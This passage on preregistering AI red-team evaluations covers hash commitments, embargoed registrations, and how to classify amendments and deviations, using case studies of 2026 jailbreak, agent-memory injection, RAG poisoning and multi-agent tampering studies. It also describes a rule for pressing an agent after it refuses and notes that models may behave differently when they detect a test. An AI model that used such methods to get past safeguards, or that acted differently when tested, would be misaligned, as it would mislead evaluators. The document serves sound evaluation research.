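Developers collect training text from the web, so a later version of the target model may have seen a public protocol and pass its scenarios without being any safer on new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private for this reason. It also warns that a model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test. A familiar scenario could be such a cue. A target that can search the web might also find the protocol during the test. When the subject is more dangerous than painkillers, effective probes are also useful to attackers.

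Most of the specimen can be public, including the estimand, the stopping rule and the analysis, since nobody gains much from reading them. The team can withhold the scenarios, the wording of the probes, and the branching table if it would show readers how to attack a model.

A team can keep details of its registration secret with an embargo. It files the complete document with a registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF), which records the date and keeps the text private until the embargo ends. The date is good evidence because an outside organisation holds the file. Until the embargo ends, though, readers have to take the contents on trust, and the team depends on the registry's security. An embargo is also unsuitable for anything that should never become public.

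A team can keep the registration's text private until after the run by first publishing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The usual method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 hash. After the run, the team publishes the file, and anyone can hash it and compare the result with the published hash.

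A match proves that the file is the one the team had when it published the hash. It doesn't prove that the team followed the plan, hadn't already run the test, or had only one plan. A dishonest team could publish ten hashes and later open only the most favourable one, or none. An embargoed registration that opens automatically stops the team from keeping an unwelcome plan hidden. If the team instead lists every hash under one study name and promises to open them all, any unopened hash is easy to spot.

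A hash can also leak information about the document. Suppose an outsider knows everything in it except which of 512 branching rules the team chose. A computer can hash all 512 versions in a moment and see which one matches the published hash. The team can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it, and revealing the string with the file. The team also has to keep the original file unchanged, because saving it in another format will change the hash.

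The hash needs a date that the team can't alter. Git, the version-control program most software teams use, normally takes the date of each saved version from the user's own computer, so a hash in a private Git repository is weak evidence of when the registration was written. Depositing the hash with a registry, or posting it somewhere that adds its own date, gives much stronger evidence.

In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) report four preregistered studies of harnesses, meaning the prompts, token limits, retry rules and other software around a model. For the last study, they filed an embargoed registration with OSF and recorded a SHA-256 hash, freezing the plan at 07:23 UTC on 3 November 2026. But they didn't record one required set of hashes before the first call of the replication run. They logged this as a deviation after they knew the results, and relabelled every finding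 of that study as descriptive. The relabelling was reasonable, because a hash recorded late can't show that a file stayed the same in the meantime.

Secrecy can continue after publication, but it makes results harder to check. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports on attacks that adapt over many rounds. The researchers kept the attacks and the model's answers private and analysed numerical summaries. That limits misuse, but no human had audited the classifier that decided which attacks succeeded, and outsiders can't rescore the answers themselves. Letting a few trusted outsiders read a random sample would help a red team in this position.

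### Planned branches, amendments and deviations

When the judge labels a first reply partial and the software sends probe C, the team is following its plan. The final report doesn't need to explain this branch, but it does need to state how many conversations took it.

An amendment is a change the team makes before it has seen any outcomes the change could affect. Suppose a rehearsal with a simulated model shows, the day before the run, that probe C names the wrong medicine in 12 scenarios. The team corrects the file, registers a new version with the date and the reason, and leaves the old version in place. Since there are no results yet, they can't have influenced the correction.

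A deviation is a change made after outcomes are known. Suppose that 120 conversations into the run, a tester notices that the judge has been labelling "follow the packet" as safe, and the team now wants to label it partial. Lin accepts such changes if the researchers explain them and report the original analysis beside the revised one. That is easy in most experiments because both analyses use the same data, but in a conditional protocol, changing the gate changes which probes are sent and therefore what data is collected. Some of the remaining 180 conversations would get probe C instead of the A or B the registered rule would have sent, so the team could no longer carry out the registered analysis on the full set. The team should finish all 300 conversations under the registered rule, report the result, and test the new label on fresh conversations.

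Whether a change is an amendment or a deviation depends on what people had seen when they made it. A tester who has read 30 transcripts knows something about the failure rate even if nobody has calculated it. Xu and Chen therefore logged what they had seen and stated it in each addendum. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026), a study of attacks on a system that looks up building regulations, froze its hypotheses on 4 October 2026 and then numbered and dated each amendment. Each entry names the hypotheses it affects, so a reader interested in one result can skip the rest. One amendment set the attack budget for a single hypothesis on 5 October, before any run that would test it.

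Extending a study after seeing its results is a common deviation. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the researchers continued to round 24 after seeing the results at round 12, and they label everything after round 12 exploratory. A team can also deviate in what it claims. Alotaibi and Ahmed, who studied layered safeguards using single-turn attacks, registered a hypothesis about whether combined safeguards wrongly refuse harmless requests as often as independent errors would predict. They reported a broader claim, that wrongful refusals are what limits the number of layers, and disclosed that it differed from the registered hypothesis.

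*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) makes such shifts easy to spot. A table lists each registered prediction whose result appears in the main text, along with the observed value and what it means for the prediction. The paper lists later changes to the rules separately from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing the data.

A planned branch can be a mistake. In the registration for *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, the researchers planned to replace any model on which the attack succeeded less than 10% of the time in a baseline condition. Two models had rates of 0.0% and 0.9%, but the researchers traced these to a programming error and kept both models. With the error fixed, both rates were 100%. Following the rule would have removed two suitable models. The researchers reported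 the departure from the registration and the reason for it. A branch that responds to a surprisingly low rate should probably begin with a check of the software.

Software can also prevent accidental departures from the protocol. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), a run can't start unless the protocol file matches the committed version byte for byte. Researchers can add to the log of deviations but can't edit earlier entries. One of the study's 15 planned runs kept failing. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers recorded that another failure would count as missing data. Without that entry, they could have kept retrying until they got a number they liked. The fifth attempt failed, and they left the result missing.

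### Eleven revisions in 26 days

Changes to a real study can be hard to classify. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an attacker alters a user's requirements as several AI agents pass them to one another. In their main comparison, with Qwen3-8B, adding a digital signature and an automatic check to the list of requirements reduced unsafe decisions under attack from 69.4% to 9.0%. They froze the first version of their plan on 17 October 2026, with hashes covering the text, code, tasks and configuration, and had issued eleven numbered revisions by 12 November.

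| Date | Main changes | What the team already knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19–20 October | Simpler launch rules, clearer field names, postponement of a second model (Llama-3.1-8B) | No results, since no model had run |
| 21 October | Fix to the software that reads the models' answers | Answer formats from a failed pilot, but no scores |
| 21 October | gpt-oss-20b in place of Llama; a new kind of attack | The main Qwen3-8B results |
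| 10 November | gemma-4-12b as a third confirmatory model | Results from earlier models, but none from gemma-4-12b on the study's tasks |
| 12 November | A new safety check, for use on saved runs | The published results and the contents of one saved run |

Several decisions needed no revision because the original plan covered them. The pilot's speed determined how much of the design the team could run in 20 hours, which turned out to be all of it. The plan also said that one comparison would count as a formal test only if it had at least 60 usable pairs. The team expected to fall short, but Qwen3-8B gave 61. gpt-oss-20b gave only four, so the team described that result without formally testing it. Without this threshold, nobody could rule out that the team had included the comparison because it came out well.

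The pilot failed because Qwen3-8B wrapped its answers in an extra layer of formatting that the software couldn't read. The team stopped and issued a new version, as the plan required. The amendment is convincing because the pilot used separate tasks and produced no scores, so the team couldn't have adjusted the fix to favour its hypothesis.

Postponing Llama is less clear-cut. The plan listed the order in which the team would cut parts of the study if time ran short, and none of those cuts removed the second model entirely. Chen and colleagues therefore list the postponement as a deviation, even though they had not yet run any model. They later replaced Llama with gpt-oss-20b, before calling either one, because Llama had been unstable in their other studies.

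The late addition of gemma-4-12b falls between an amendment and a deviation. Chen and colleagues fixed the plan before giving that model any of the study's tasks, so its results are a real test of the hypotheses, and the two main findings held up. But they decided to add a third model after they knew how the earlier ones had done. If a team adds models while the results are good and stops when they turn bad, the reported results will look better than they should. Chen and colleagues' log shows readers which models the team planned, ran and dropped. It also records that the team made no correction for testing the same hypotheses on several models, though the effects were large enough that a correction would hardly matter.

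The log also records aborted launches. A fault stopped the first launch of gpt-oss-20b before it processed any of the study's tasks, and the lost time forced the team to run a smaller version. A safety guard stopped two attempts with gemma-4-12b, partly because it misidentified the model's own server as another program. Researchers could look at some results from an unlogged launch and then start again. Recording that a launch made no calls to the model on the study's tasks rules this out.

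The results of the 12 November safety check need the most caution. The check blocked every unsafe decision the new attack had caused in all three confirmatory models. The team froze it before applying it to those runs, but had taken its list of suspicious phrases partly from the attack's own templates. Chen and colleagues call the result a best case. They label two further analyses post hoc, including one that replayed the saved runs with a different signature method.

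Six of the eleven revisions are dated 21 October, and the main results came in partway through them. The dates don't show which of these revisions came before the results, so a log should also record times, as Xu and Chen did to the second for three of their four studies. Readers can use the hashes printed in the finished paper to check that the published archive is the one it describes. To confirm when the team wrote each version, they would need a copy of its hash that someone outside the team had received at the time.

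### What red teams have registered so far

Five full-text searches of arXiv papers from June 2025 onwards found no multi-turn red-team study that had registered its complete protocol, including the branching rule. Such a study may still exist, because the searches didn't cover the OSF and AsPredicted registries, PubMed or the wider web, and embargoed registrations are hard to find with any search.

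The nearest match was *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (2026), which tests defences against tampering with a conversation's history. Before the large runs, the researchers registered the protocol, claims, thresholds, sample sizes and statistical plan, and have published the registration with its log of amendments. The undefended conversations they use for comparison run to 15 turns. The searches didn't establish whether any message in the study depended on the model's previous reply.

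*Alignment Backfire* (2026) put groups of AI agents into scripted scenarios of coercion and exclusion. The researchers registered three of its four studies with OSF, one of them between an exploratory stage and a confirmatory one. They updated another registration twice because they had to substitute models. These registrations have dates from an outside registry, as does the one for *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, which registered its test with AsPredicted for models that had not come out yet. Several of the other teams instead kept their registrations in their own code repositories.

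Detailed branching rules also exist, though apparently they weren't registered. Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, tested AI agents that had access to a malicious tool and published a rule for pressing an agent further after it refused. The tester sends a second message only after a refusal, choosing from five prepared messages according to the reason for the refusal. That rule would fit the specimen's branching field almost unchanged. Nepal and colleagues had an even fuller protocol for their conversations with a user in crisis, and could have registered it by uploading their existing files.
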